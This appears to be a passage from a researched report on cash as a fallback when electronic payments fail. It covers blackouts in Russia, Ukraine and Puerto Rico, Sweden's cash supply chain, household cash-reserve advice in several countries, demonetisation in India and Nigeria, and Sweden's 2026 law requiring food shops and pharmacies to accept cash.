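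It is hard to say how much of this rise came from the shutdowns. The Bank of Russia's *Cash and cashless payments* (2026), which summarises the central bank's annual poll, found that households were stocking up in case they could not pay by card. The Moscow Times' *Russians Are Rushing for Cash. Should the Kremlin Be Worried?* (2026) dates the start of the rise to February, when routine signal jamming began to knock out terminals. But interest rates on deposits were falling at the same time. Alexei Zabotkin, a deputy governor of the central bank, argues that people had held unusually little cash while deposits paid 20 per cent or more, and are now catching up. Stricter bank checks, which had blocked many cards and transfers, gave people another reason to withdraw cash.

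The Bank of Russia's *Payment trends in Russia* (2026) reports that the non-cash share of retail turnover fell by half a percentage point in the second quarter, to 88.4 per cent. Prime's *Доля безналичных платежей в розничном обороте выросла в третьем квартале* (2026) puts it at 88.5 per cent in the third, higher than a year earlier. Shop till data reported by Nemoskva (2026) show a larger shift, with cash at 28 per cent of payments in the first quarter, up from 26 per cent, and at 30 per cent in April. The figures may differ because the central bank measures the value of sales, while the till data may count the number of purchases, and people often pay cash for small ones. On either measure, most Russians went on paying electronically whenever they could, and most of the extra notes seem to have been kept in reserve.

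### Ukraine's blackout-ready bank branches

Ukraine has concentrated on helping people get cash during power cuts, a problem that Spain and Russia left to their customers. After Russian missile strikes on the electricity grid, the National Bank of Ukraine and the largest banks drew up a list of 760 branches, in Kyiv and 275 other settlements, that would keep operating through long outages. This grew into Power Banking, a shared network of branches with alternative power, backup communications, extra staff and more frequent cash deliveries.

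The central bank asked every bank to equip 35 per cent of its branches. According to the National Bank of Ukraine, 14 large banks supplied about 70 per cent of the Power Banking network in its earlier stages. Mezha reported that the network had 1,827 branches after 640 joined in a single month. By October 2025 it had 2,396, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025). The Association of Ukrainian Banks' *The map of POWER BANKING network branches is now in Action* puts a network of about that size at almost 55 per cent of the country's working branches.

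The branches serve each other's customers, which matters when someone's own bank has no power. Oschadbank, a state-owned bank with 442 branches in the network, lets customers of any bank withdraw cash, send transfers and pay utility bills (Oschadbank, 2026). The National Bank of Ukraine also allows people to withdraw larger amounts from the cash machines of any member bank to build up a reserve. Customers can download the map of branches beforehand, since they may have no internet when they need it.

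The evidence that this works is encouraging but thin, and nearly all of it comes from the central bank. Its governor, Andriy Pyshnyy, said that all 33 of the network's branches in Chernihiv were working after a blackout there in October 2025. In interview remarks published by 112.ua, he said he had visited a Kharkiv branch that was serving customers on a morning when shelling had cut the city's power. After one mass attack left parts of several regions, including Kyiv, without electricity, only one large bank had problems, according to UNN's *Banking system works stably after enemy attack*. None of these reports gives the share of card payments that failed, the length of the queues or the amount of cash that branches handed out. An open branch lets people withdraw cash, but it doesn't show whether nearby shops could take cards.

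### When the power stays off for weeks

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to all of Puerto Rico, a US territory in the Caribbean, and the last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. Many shops took only cash for weeks, and people queued for hours at the few banks and cash machines that were open.

When payments fail for a few hours, whether people can pay depends mostly on the cash they are already carrying. Those without cash can often wait, as many Spaniards did, and shops' losses depend more on whether they have generators than on how customers want to pay. After several days, people have to buy food again and shops need change. After several weeks, almost everyone has to withdraw cash, because even careful households have spent their reserve and their next wages or pension will be paid into their accounts. By then, getting banknotes to people matters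 more than how many they held at the start.

Official advice on household cash reserves suits shorter emergencies. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about 72 hours of essentials. That would have been plenty for the Iberian blackout, and it would help a Muscovite through most of a week of intermittent shutdowns. In Puerto Rico it would have run out within days, and households would then have needed nearby bank branches like Ukraine's.

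## How cash works as a fallback, and what it depends on

People can pay with banknotes without a computer, but the notes reach them through a chain of depots, vans and machines, and most of that chain needs electricity, a data connection or both. Sweden's chain is fairly easy to follow because very few firms run it and the Riksbank describes it in detail.

### From the central bank to the till and back

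The Riksbank issues Sweden's notes and coins and destroys them when they wear out. Swedish law requires it to run at least five offices where firms can collect and return notes, according to the Riksbank's *Cash management offices* (2026). It already had offices in Märsta, Jönköping and Umeå, and it opened one in Malmö in 2025 and one in Sundsvall on 1 January 2026. It also has a backup office in Falun, according to the Riksbank's *The flow of cash* (2025). The offices can hand over notes without outside approval, but their vaults, alarms and counting machines need power.

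Only Bankomat, which the five largest banks own, and Loomis, a cash transport company, have agreements to collect notes from these offices. Loomis will also store some of the Riksbank's cash in three of its own depots. Vans don't depend on the electricity grid as tills do, but they need fuel, crews and a way to tell the crews where to go.

Loomis was Sweden's only cash transport company for several years, until Bankomat started its own transport business in 2025. The two firms may not be able to replace each other. Bankomat's vans serve its own machines, while shops get their change and send off their takings almost exclusively through Loomis, according to Finextra's *Sweden's central bank threatens banks with legislation to protect access to cash*.

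Cash machines are the weakest point in a blackout because they need power, a data connection and the customer's bank to approve each withdrawal. Sweden had 1,947 machines in 2024, down from 2,049 a year earlier (Swedish Bankers' Association, *Bank and finance statistics 2025*, 2025). Bankomat operates most of them (Riksbank, *Payments Report 2024*, 2024).

People can also withdraw cash at the tills of ICA supermarkets, which make up about 41 per cent of the withdrawal points that Swedish banks count towards their legal duty to provide cash. But only customers of ICA Banken or Swedbank can do this, and only if the shop thinks it has enough cash in the till.

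A banknote already in a wallet depends on no other system until it is spent. To accept it during a power cut, the cashier has to be able to open the drawer and keep a written record. The shop then has to get its takings to a bank. Deposit machines accept no coins and only about SEK 500 to 1,000 a day. Many shops need to deposit more than that, so they have to pay for a collection service.

| Step | What it needs | Who provides it in Sweden |
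|---|---|---|
| Central bank office | Power for vaults and counting machines | The Riksbank, at five sites and a backup |
| Transport | Fuel, and phones or data to direct the crews | Loomis and Bankomat |
| Cash machine | Power, data and the customer's bank | Bankomat, for most machines |
| Withdrawal at a supermarket | Power, data, the customer's bank and cash in the till | ICA, for customers of two banks |
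| Wallet | Nothing | The household |
| Payment at the till | Light and change | Shops that take cash |
| Depositing the takings | Transport or a deposit machine, and the shop's bank | Almost entirely Loomis, apart from small deposits |

In a blackout, then, the only dependable part of the chain is the short stretch from the wallet to the till.

### When the cash machines failed and the cards worked

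The cash supply chain can also break down without a power cut or attack. In 2025, Bankomat took over cash transport and the filling of its machines from Loomis, and the change went badly. Between May and September, up to 30 per cent of its cash and deposit machines were out of service at times. According to the Riksbank, some counties had only one or a few working machines. Service returned to normal during the autumn and winter.

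Even so, the banks met their legal target for withdrawals, which allows no more than 0.3 per cent of the population to live over 25 kilometres from a withdrawal point. The ICA tills count towards the target, even though most banks' customers can't use them. The target doesn't cover capacity. The Swedish Post and Telecom Authority, which checks compliance, calculated that 838 machines in the three largest cities, more than two-fifths of all the machines in the country, could close without the banks missing the target.

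Few people were in real difficulty that summer, because they could fall back on cards and Swish when cash failed. The Riksbank concluded that firms need contingency plans for changes of this size and that parallel systems such as cards and mobile payments are important. If a large electronic outage had hit in the same months, people trying to get cash would have found many of the machines shut.

### Why a fallback weakens when people stop using it

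Much of the cost of handling cash stays the same however little of it people use. A van trip to a remote town costs about as much whether the van delivers 100,000 kronor or a million. Suppose, for illustration, that a cash machine costs 200,000 kronor a year to rent, fill and repair. Swedish machines averaged about 24,000 withdrawals each in 2024, so each withdrawal would cost about 8 kronor. If customers made half as many withdrawals, each would cost nearly 17 kronor.

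Operators seem to be holding that cost down by closing machines. Withdrawals fell by 8 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 50 million to 46 million, but withdrawals per machine fell by only about 3 per cent because there were fewer machines. Each closure makes cash less convenient and gives people another reason to use a card. In 2025, 56 per cent of Swedes told the Riksbank that they sometimes withdrew cash, down from 71 per cent two years earlier. Withdrawals from Bankomat's machines fell by 14 per cent in the first half of that year, compared with an average of 10 per cent a year over the past decade, though the machine failures probably explain part of the drop.

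The Riksbank surveyed 898 small businesses in autumn 2025 and found that 67 per cent accepted cash. The share was much higher among those selling food, medicine and fuel. About half of those that refused cash had stopped accepting it in the past five years. They most often cited the security risk, then the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty of depositing takings. At businesses that did accept cash, customers used it for only about 7 per cent of payments.

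That low share becomes a problem when cards fail, because shops keep only enough change for their usual cash customers. A grocery shop with 500 customers a day, 35 of whom normally pay in cash, might keep a till float of perhaps 2,000 kronor, which is plenty for those 35. If cards stop working and customers use 500-krona notes to buy 200 kronor's worth of food, each needs 300 kronor back. After six customers, the shop has plenty of money in the drawer but not enough change for the seventh. Getting more change is hard even on a normal day, because Swedish cash machines don't give out coins or the smaller notes.

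Staff and customers also lose practice with cash. A cashier who sees only a few notes a day will be slower to count change and less sure of spotting a forgery. The Riksbank therefore asks households to pay in cash now and then, partly so that people can recognise genuine notes and partly to keep the cash-handling system running. The request is awkward because each person who follows it accepts a small inconvenience for a shared benefit, and seven in ten Swedish households say they could manage without cash.

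The decline is uneven, however. The average value of notes and coins in circulation fell from SEK 65 billion in 2022 to SEK 56 billion in 2025, but by only SEK 1 billion in the last of those years. The number of central bank offices has grown. Cash machines, shops' cash services and the everyday habit of using cash are declining, and these are the parts of the cash system that the public deals with directly.

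### How much cash to keep at home

In March 2026 the Riksbank began recommending that households keep about SEK 1,000 in cash per adult, in mixed denominations. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) describes this as enough for a week's essential purchases. The Riksbank based the figure on the Swedish Consumer Agency's 2025 estimate of households' monthly food spending and on official statistics on a single adult's food spending, which it converted to a weekly amount before adding a small margin. SEK 1,000 is about €90, according to Payment Expert's *Why Sweden is urging households to keep cash again* (2026).

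The Dutch amounts, €70 per adult and €30 per child, come from the National Forum on the Payment System, which brings together the central bank (DNB), commercial banks, shops and consumer groups. Nibud, an institute that studies household budgets, calculated them. According to DNB's *NFPS advice* (2025), they should cover three days of minimum spending on water, food, medicine and transport. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Recommendations for citizens* suggests 250 kroner per person, because an adult Dane spends around 70 kroner a day on food.

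| Country | Recommended cash | Meant to last | Per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | SEK 1,000 (about €90) per adult | A week | About €13 | Food, with a small margin |
| Netherlands | €70 per adult, €30 per child | Three days | About €23 per adult | Water, food, medicine and transport |
| Denmark | DKK 250 (about €33) per person | At least three days | About €11 | Food |

The Swedish total is the highest, but the Dutch amount is nearly twice as much per day because it covers more than food. The durations differ because each follows its country's general emergency advice. The Dutch government tells households to prepare for 72 hours, whereas a Swedish government brochure had already suggested keeping enough cash for at least a week, without naming a sum. Norway and Finland have also given advice on cash without naming an amount, according to *Sweden Advises Citizens to Stash Cash*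 from Cash Matters, a cash industry campaign. Finland's guidance mentions cash for a few days' necessary purchases and warns that card payments will stop soon after the power fails.

All three central banks also recommend having other ways to pay, such as a physical card and a payment app. Denmark recommends two cards from different networks but says that both can come from the same bank. Two such cards would help in a network failure like Visa's in 2018 but not in a bank failure like Barclays' in 2025. DNB's *Cash in your emergency kit*, by contrast, suggests that household members with separate accounts could hold them at different banks.

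To address the shortage of change, the same Dutch guidance recommends keeping about 50 coins and some small notes, and advises against breaking a €50 note on a small purchase just to get them. The forum also tells shops to hold enough change for three days without electronic payments.

People seem to follow this advice fairly well. DNB's *Majority of consumers aware of advice on cash for emergencies* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of more than 1,700 Dutch consumers surveyed knew the recommended amounts and 58 per cent had that much cash. In Sweden, just over 40 per cent of households had at least SEK 1,000 per adult at home, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). The gap may narrow, because the Dutch survey took place about nine months after the advice came out, while the Swedish figure dates from around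 the time Sweden's advice was announced. Many Dutch people already kept some cash, so the Dutch figure doesn't show how much the advice achieved.

### What SEK 1,000 per adult would buy

Sweden has roughly 8.4 million adults. If each kept SEK 1,000 at home, they would hold SEK 8.4 billion in total, or about 15 per cent of the cash in circulation. The share of usable cash would be somewhat higher, because the circulation figure includes notes that are no longer valid, according to the Riksbank's *Statistics on banknotes and coins*, and some Swedish notes are stuck abroad. There would still be enough notes.

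Statistics Sweden's *Food sales, 2024* (2025) puts food and drink sales, including alcohol, at SEK 402 billion in 2024. That is about SEK 7.7 billion a week, so the SEK 8.4 billion in cash would pay for seven and a half days of food and drink. Grocery sales figures from HUI, a Swedish retail research company, total SEK 315 billion for 2025 before VAT, or about SEK 6.8 billion a week with VAT at 12 per cent. At that rate, the cash would last between eight and nine days.

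Household spending on fuel and medicine is harder to estimate, partly because the state pays for much of the medicine that Swedes collect from pharmacies. Assuming households spend SEK 2 billion a week on the two together, the cash would last about six days. If they spend SEK 1 billion, it would last closer to seven days, and if they spend SEK 3 billion, five and a half.

| Spending to cover | Per week (SEK billion) | Days that SEK 8.4 billion lasts |
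|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Food, drink, fuel and medicine (SEK 2 billion assumed for fuel and medicine) | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Everything people buy at card terminals | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| All household consumption | 52.8 | 1.1 |

The card terminal figure comes from the Swedish Bankers' Association. Statistics Sweden's *Household consumption indicator* (2026) put total household consumption at SEK 226 billion in September 2026. The Riksbank's claim of about a week therefore holds for necessities, but only if people buy little else.

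The Swedish benchmark of SEK 1,000 per adult works less well for some families. A single person's food costs SEK 3,560 a month, or about SEK 820 a week, according to Swedbank, which leaves a little of the SEK 1,000 for other things. Two adults with two teenagers spend SEK 12,497 a month on food. Their recommended SEK 2,000 would run out in about five days, because the benchmark has no allowance for children. In either case, food already at home would make the cash last longer.

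The national total also does not show how cash is distributed among households. If only the 40 per cent of households who already meet the benchmark had cash, and each held exactly SEK 1,000 per adult, the country would hold about SEK 3.4 billion, or two to three days of necessities nationally. In practice, those households could manage for about six days and many others for one or two. Around one household in five has no cash at home.

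Bringing everyone up to the benchmark would take at most about SEK 5 billion in extra withdrawals. That is about four weeks of normal withdrawals from Swedish cash machines, which paid out SEK 66 billion in 2024, or nearly SEK 1.3 billion a week. The extra demand would hardly strain the machines if it were spread over several months, but it could empty them if it came in the days after a scare, as the withdrawal surges after the invasion of Ukraine and the Iberian blackout did.

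After the first week, the SEK 8.4 billion would be in shops' tills and safes. If transport firms collected it and people could withdraw it again, the same notes could pay for the second week's food. To supply all SEK 9.7 billion a week, though, cash machines would have to pay out seven to eight times as much as normal, with fewer of them working. Shops could return some cash directly by paying their staff from the till, but this would help few people other than those employees.

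### What cash cannot pay for

Households and firms make most of their large payments without cash, even when they have plenty of it. In 2024 Swedes made 2.6 billion electronic transfers, including Swish payments, and 570 million direct debits, or about 60 million payments a week in total. Cash could replace only some of these.

- **Salaries and pensions.** If five million workers take home SEK 25,000 a month each, which is a rough figure, the monthly payroll is SEK 125 billion. That is more than twice the value of every note and coin in circulation. Employers would also have to collect the notes, guard them and record who had received what.
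- **Rent and bills.** Since the company ClearOn closed a service called Kassagirot, there have been very few places to pay a bill in cash, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2022* (2022). Landlords and electricity companies would have to send staff to collect the money or wait for it.
- **Purchases at a distance.** Eighty per cent of Swedes had shopped online in the month before the Riksbank's 2025 survey. A courier can take cash at the door if the seller allows it, but no one can buy a train ticket or medicine from a website with a banknote.
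- **Payments between firms.** A supermarket that takes only cash still has to pay its wholesaler, often millions of kronor at a time. Moving such sums in notes would need guards and vans that are already busy.

Large cash purchases may also become harder, since the Riksbank has recommended a SEK 10,000 limit on retail cash purchases to hinder money laundering. Most everyday purchases are well below that limit.

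Many payments that cash can't replace can wait. Firms usually give one another several weeks to pay an invoice, and a landlord loses little if the rent arrives five days late. Food, medicine and fuel are more urgent, but they are mostly cheap enough to buy with notes, so cash covers these purchases in a short outage. If the outage lasts past payday, the delayed payments start to matter too.

### When the state withdrew the notes

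A banknote keeps its value only as long as its issuer honors it. India and Nigeria cancelled notes that people were using every day, and both ran short of cash without any technical failure.

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up about 86 per cent of the currency by value. He said the measure would combat untaxed wealth, corruption and counterfeiting. People could deposit the old notes in a bank until 30 December, but the government had not printed nearly enough new ones, and cash machines at first let people withdraw only 2,000 rupees a day, then about $30. The new 2,000 rupee note was a different size, so technicians had to adjust the country's roughly 200,000 machines to dispense it. By early January, cash in circulation had fallen by about half.

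The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Gita Gopinath and two co-authors later compared Indian districts that received many new notes with districts that received few. Economic activity fell further where notes were scarcer, and people there took up electronic payments faster. They estimated that the shortage cut employment and output in the last quarter of 2016 by at least 2 percentage points. The effects faded over the following months as new notes arrived. The Reserve Bank of India reported that more than 99 per cent of the cancelled notes had come back, so owners of hidden cash had mostly found a way to deposit it.

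Nigeria gave more warning but still caused a severe cash shortage. In October 2022 its central bank announced new designs for the 200, 500 and 1,000 naira notes. It issued the new notes on 15 December and set the old ones to expire on 31 January 2023, then extended the deadline to 10 February. It also capped withdrawals and released too few new notes to replace the old ones. Cash in circulation fell by 70 per cent, from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to just under 1 trillion in February.

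During Nigeria's cash shortage in early 2023, people queued for hours at banks, and protesters attacked some branches. Street agents, who give out cash in exchange for a card payment or transfer, at times charged 20 per cent or more. Electronic payments gave limited relief because many transfers failed as customers rushed to use them. On 3 March the Supreme Court ruled that the old notes should stay valid until the end of the year, and about ten days later the central bank told banks to comply. Economic growth slowed to 2.3 per cent in the first quarter, from 3.5 per cent in the quarter before, and the national statistics office blamed the cash shortage.

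Sweden has replaced its notes without similar disruption. It introduced a new series in two stages between October 2015 and June 2017, and each time the old and new notes circulated together for about nine months. Nigerians had less than two months and Indians had about four hours. Short notice was only part of the problem in both countries, since even a long warning would not have helped if the new notes had not been ready.

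These cases show that the state can block cash payments by cancelling a whole denomination, just as a shop can by refusing a customer's notes. The state cannot easily cancel only one person's notes, because notes do not carry their owner's name, so cancelling a denomination harms everyone who uses it.

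## The Riksbank's reports and Sweden's 2026 cash law

Sweden has made cash easier to use, whereas India and Nigeria made theirs harder to use, at least for a while. Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to accept notes and coins, even though only 5 per cent of Swedes used cash for their latest purchase in a shop. Less than a decade ago, two-thirds of Swedish retailers said they would stop taking cash by 2030, according to a study from the Stockholm university KTH that the news agency TT cited in Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026).

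The government made this change even though shoppers were still abandoning cash. It feared that cash would stop being a working means of payment, which would leave people who cannot pay digitally with no alternative and the country with no fallback in a crisis.

### From access to preparedness

The first protection for cash, in force since January 2021, requires Sweden's six largest banks to provide places where consumers can withdraw cash and firms can deposit their takings. Cash use kept falling, and in 2023 a government inquiry into payments called for a new review of whether cash needed new laws. The finance ministry's Cash Inquiry followed in 2024 and became the basis of the 2026 law, according to *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, the report on the bill by the finance committee (Finansutskottet) of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament.

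The Riksbank pushed in the same direction. It published its Payments Report every year from 2019 to 2022, skipped 2023, and has published it each spring since. In 2024 it recommended a law on the right to pay in cash. That September it told the finance ministry that banks' cash services were "inadequate", according to Cash Matters' *Sweden's Central Bank Calls for Stronger Pro-cash Laws* (2024). Its recommendations then became more specific:

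| Subject | The Riksbank's position in 2025 | Its position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to accept cash | For sellers of essential goods and for public fees, such as those at health centres | Supported the government's narrower bill, but wanted it to consider adding staffed petrol stations |
| Banks' cash services | Deposit machines have limits too low for shops and take no coins | Banks should have to offer shops suitable services, and the rules on which withdrawal points count should be stricter |
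| Cap on cash purchases | A cap, with no amount | SEK 10,000 |
| Offline card payments | Possible by mid-2026 | An agreement due to take effect on 1 July, with Swish to follow |
| Cash at home | No recommended amount | About SEK 1,000 per adult |

The Riksbank set out its 2025 position on public fees in *Introduce obligation to accept cash and strengthen banks' responsibility for cash*, a summary of its reply to the Cash Inquiry. By 2026 it rated the payment system's resilience as generally high, but it had turned its attention to how people would pay in a war. When presenting the new report, its governor, Erik Thedéen, and a colleague warned that relying too much on single services and countries makes Sweden vulnerable (Thedéen and Ritola 2026, *Measures needed to reduce vulnerability and increase inclusion in the payments market*).

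The e-krona, the Riksbank's possible central bank digital currency, has become less urgent. The Riksbank started studying it in 2017, when falling cash use meant the public might soon hold no central bank money, and began testing the technology in a pilot in 2020. The 2023 payments inquiry found too little need to issue one at the time. In its reply, the Riksbank asked only that Sweden be ready to launch an e-krona quickly if nearby countries introduced digital currencies.

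The 2026 report recommends an inquiry into the legal changes that an e-krona would need. The inquiry would start only once the EU has finalised its digital euro law and the ECB has decided to issue the currency. A bill and a vote in the Riksdag would have to follow. Until then, notes and coins are the only central bank money the Swedish public can hold.

### What the September 2025 survey found

The figure of 5 per cent comes from a survey that the Riksbank has run regularly since 2010. Between 8 and 19 September 2025, 2,008 randomly selected people aged 18 to 84 responded, and the Riksbank weighted their answers by gender, age and region. The figure was 10 per cent in 2023. With a sample of this size, chance would typically move a result near 5 per cent by about one percentage point either way, so cash use almost certainly fell. However, the question is about each person's latest purchase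 and does not measure the share of money that people spend in cash.

Nearly all the payments that have moved away from cash are now made by card. Physical debit cards accounted for 61 per cent of people's latest shop purchases, and cards stored in phones for 18 per cent, twice the share in 2023. Although 91 per cent of people had used Swish in the previous month, only 2 per cent had used it for their latest shop purchase. If the card networks failed, most Swedes would therefore have to pay by a method they do not normally use at the till.

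Almost half of the respondents thought the decline of cash was somewhat or very negative, about the same as in 2023 but up from 36 per cent in 2022. The Riksbank suggests that the invasion of Ukraine has made people more aware of crises. Those who said they needed cash mentioned technical faults, such as an internet failure, and readiness for a crisis or war.

About eight in ten people said they had cash at home, but many of them have less than the recommended SEK 1,000 per adult. Swedes increasingly treat cash as an emergency reserve, which helps on the first day of an outage but gives shops little reason to keep handling it.

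In the Riksbank's survey of small businesses, 86 per cent said they could take payments if their usual internet connection failed. Most of them, or 61 per cent of businesses, named cash and Swish as their main backup. Swish helps when a shop's broadband fails but not when the mobile network is down too.

### Rules for the firms behind the payments

The Riksbank has a legal duty to ensure that the public can make payments in peacetime crises and during "heightened alert", the state of readiness that Sweden can declare when at war or in danger of war. To do this, it sets binding preparedness rules for companies it considers especially important for payments. The rules cover banks, payment apps, electronic identification, payment infrastructure, and the firms that store, count and transport cash.

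In 2025 the Riksbank supervised these companies for the first time. It collected information from all twelve and concluded that they met the requirements "to a sufficient extent". The result is only partly reassuring, because the Riksbank checked the requirements for peacetime crises and left those for heightened alert until 2026. It also relied on what the companies reported about their own work, and even good plans may not have been used yet.

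The wartime requirements are much more demanding. Sweden's defence planning for 2025 to 2030 assumes that the country could face an armed attack, and requires it to cope with a war in Europe that seriously disrupts important functions of society for at least three months. This planning assumption applies to all of civil defence and does not mean that the Riksbank expects payments to stop for that long. But SEK 1,000 per adult covers about a week of necessities, so for most of a three-month disruption people would depend on these companies to keep electronic payments running or cash moving.

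The Riksbank is rewriting the rules and plans for the new version to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is considering whether the rules should cover more companies, and it wants to clarify what companies must do under heightened alert. It says it will try to keep the companies' costs proportionate. The government has also proposed a crisis group for the financial sector, led by the Riksbank, in which authorities and selected companies would manage serious disruptions together.

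The preparedness rules do not cover shops. Many shops voluntarily joined the agreement on offline card payments, and the Riksdag passed a separate law on cash.

### The duty to accept cash

Swedish notes and coins were already legal tender, which in principle obliges everyone to accept them. But a buyer and a seller can agree otherwise, so a shop could refuse cash by putting up a sign saying it took only cards. The new law is meant to prevent this for food and medicine.

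Sweden's cash law (Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026)) requires food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at physical points of sale that have a staffed till. The requirement covers payments of up to SEK 5,920 in 2026. This limit is a tenth of the "price base amount", a sum that rises with prices and that Swedish law uses for many thresholds. Shops and pharmacies must accept up to 25 coins, which is at most 250 kronor because the largest Swedish coin is worth 10 kronor.

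A shop is exempt if it could not keep its premises safe while accepting cash, or could not keep them open because of the cost of handling it. It can also refuse cash for an individual sale if it has an "acceptable reason", such as a suspicion of money laundering. The Cash Inquiry had proposed further limits, including a turnover threshold for shops, but the final law has none of them. In its reply to the inquiry, the Riksbank had called such limits important to keep the duty from leading to more crime.

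The law does not define an acceptable reason for refusing cash, which could matter most in the kind of outage the Riksdag had in mind. A cashier who had run out of change might well have an acceptable reason to turn away a customer with a large note, and the law would then do little for that customer unless the shop could get more change.

The law does not cover unstaffed shops or shops that have only self-scanning tills. A chain could avoid the duty to accept cash by removing staff from its tills, but it would have to change how the shop works as well as how it takes payment.

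### What banks have to provide

The Riksdag changed the law on payment services at the same time. The change applies to banks with more than SEK 70 billion in deposits from the public (Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2010:751) om betaltjänster* (2026)). Until July, these banks had to give consumers places to withdraw cash but not to deposit it. Now they must provide both, and no more than 1.22 per cent of the population, or about 130,000 people, may live over 25 kilometres from a deposit point.

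They must also offer businesses suitable services for getting change and depositing takings, for which shops rely almost entirely on Loomis.

The Post and Telecom Authority supervises all of these duties, but only the distance targets carry a penalty. The fee is SEK 5,000 for each person without adequate access, adjusted for the bank's size. If 10,000 people lacked access, a bank with average deposits would pay SEK 50 million and one twice as large would pay SEK 100 million. Each bank decides how to meet the duty on change and takings, and the financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, cannot order a bank to do better or fine it.

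Even the part with penalties can punish only a lasting failure. It had no penalty for a brief one, which is more likely in a crisis. In July 2025, during the cash machine failures, the Post and Telecom Authority found that the banks had too few places for depositing takings and passed the case to Finansinspektionen. The regulator dropped the case because the national shortage had ended by the time it received it.

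The amendments also do not change how banks count withdrawal points. The Riksbank wants a bank to count a point only if it has a contract with the company that runs it. Under that rule, most banks could no longer count ICA's tills.

### Compliance since July

Most food shops already took cash. In April 2026 the trade association Svensk Handel asked 300 retailers with physical shops, half of them grocers, whether they accepted it. *Är kontantdöden nära?* (Zabielski, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of the grocers did, the same as in 2020, while the share among other retailers had fallen from 88 to 75 per cent. Retailers also seem to have changed their minds since the KTH study. In the 2026 survey, 78 per cent did not expect ever to stop taking cash, and 14 per cent thought they might stop in 2030 or later.

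These figures predate the law, so they cannot show whether it works, but they imply that it could raise cash acceptance in grocery stores by at most about 5 percentage points. The government acknowledged this limit and presented the law as a way to preserve existing acceptance.

There is very little evidence from after 1 July. Staunstrup (2026) wrote a month later, in *Ny lag att ta emot kontanter, men butiker nobbar redan sedlar*, that individual shops were already refusing cash, but the only example was one of Coop's 800 supermarkets. Coop had told TT before the law took effect that this shop would stay cashless after repeated robberies, which the safety exemption may well allow. One refusal announced in advance is too little evidence to tell whether defiance is widespread or shops are generally complying. No authority is responsible for checking shops, so nobody is counting refusals. If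 the Riksbank repeats its autumn survey of small businesses, the results could give the first real measure of compliance.

The law guarantees that shoppers can buy food with notes, but cash is becoming harder to get. Bankomat had about 2,200 withdrawal machines in 2014 and now has just under 1,200, according to Staunstrup. In Stockholm county the number fell from 376 in 2017 to 216 in 2025.

### Too narrow, toothless or too costly

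No party in the Riksdag opposed the bill, but the Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Centre Party and the Greens wanted to strengthen it with supervision of shops. The Centre Party's member of the finance committee warned that the law might have no effect without it, and the Greens wanted penalties as well. The government replied that acceptance of cash was already good and that shops were best placed to judge when an exemption applied, and the finance committee agreed.

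That reply is reasonable while 95 per cent of grocers take cash. But the law is meant to keep shops accepting cash even if they start to lose interest, and a shop that stopped in 2029 would face no inspection and no fine. A large chain would probably worry about its reputation, but a small shop with few cash customers has less to lose.

Critics who called the law too narrow had more success. Björn Eriksson, who chairs the pro-cash campaign Kontantupproret, argues that the state should also accept cash, for instance for medical visits and passports. The Left Party wanted the law to cover cafés, restaurants, fuel, clothes shops and public transport. Finansutskottet agreed that the law was too narrow, because it left a small part of the private sector with the main responsibility for keeping cash usable. The Riksdag therefore asked the government to investigate extending the duty to accept cash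 to some public services (Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*).

For preparedness, the most obvious omission from the cash law is fuel. The law covers only food and medicine, while the agreement on offline cards covers all three. The Riksbank points out that all the large chains with staffed petrol stations already take cash, so including them would cost little. Their acceptance of cash also makes the omission less serious for now.

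Shops object to the cost. Ulrika Dahlin, who is responsible for preparedness at the grocery trade body Svensk Dagligvaruhandel, told TT that a few companies could bear the burden of keeping the cash system going. She also complained that the law does not specify what qualifies for the safety exemption. The cost is largely fixed, as it is for cash machines. For example, a village shop that sells SEK 10 million of food a year, takes 5 per cent of it in cash and pays SEK 25,000 a year for cash collection would spend 5 per cent of its cash sales on the service. If cash use halved, that would rise to 10 per cent. By comparison, most small businesses that could estimate their total cost of taking payments told the Riksbank that it was under 2 per cent of turnover.

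The cost exemption would not help this shop, because SEK 25,000 would hardly force it to close. The Left Party wanted a wider duty but recognised that it could raise costs and the risk of robbery, and asked for an evaluation within three years. The Swedish Bankers' Association (Bankföreningen) agreed that people need to be able to pay in cash, in normal times and in a crisis, but warned that a legal duty to accept cash would increase the risk of money laundering.

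### The proposed cap of SEK 10,000

The Riksbank shares the concern about money laundering and wants to limit large cash purchases while protecting small ones. Sweden has no upper limit on cash purchases today, but a business must carry out checks on a customer who pays more than €5,000 in cash. An EU-wide limit of €10,000 (about SEK 110,000) takes effect in July 2027, and countries may set lower limits, as about half of the EU's members already have. According to the Riksbank, France, Spain and Italy allow at most €1,000, and Denmark allows at most DKK 15,000 (about SEK 21,500).

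The Riksbank first recommended a cap on cash payments in 2025. In 2026 it proposed a limit of SEK 10,000 for retail purchases, and it repeated the proposal when the government consulted on the EU rules (Riksbank's *Inför en kontantgräns på 10 000 kronor* (2026)). It argues that the cap would make it harder for criminals to turn cash into goods such as luxury products and to evade tax. The limit would be among the lowest in the EU, which the Riksbank considers reasonable because Swedes use so little cash.

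The proposed SEK 10,000 cap on cash payments would be compatible with the new law. Food shops must accept cash up to SEK 5,920. Under the cap, they could choose whether to accept amounts between that and SEK 10,000, and would have to refuse anything larger. The Social Democrats also wanted a cap, but the parliamentary finance committee (Finansutskottet) replied that the ceiling on the duty to accept cash already struck a good balance. That does not fully answer the argument for a cap, because the ceiling lets shops refuse large cash payments but does not stop them from accepting them.

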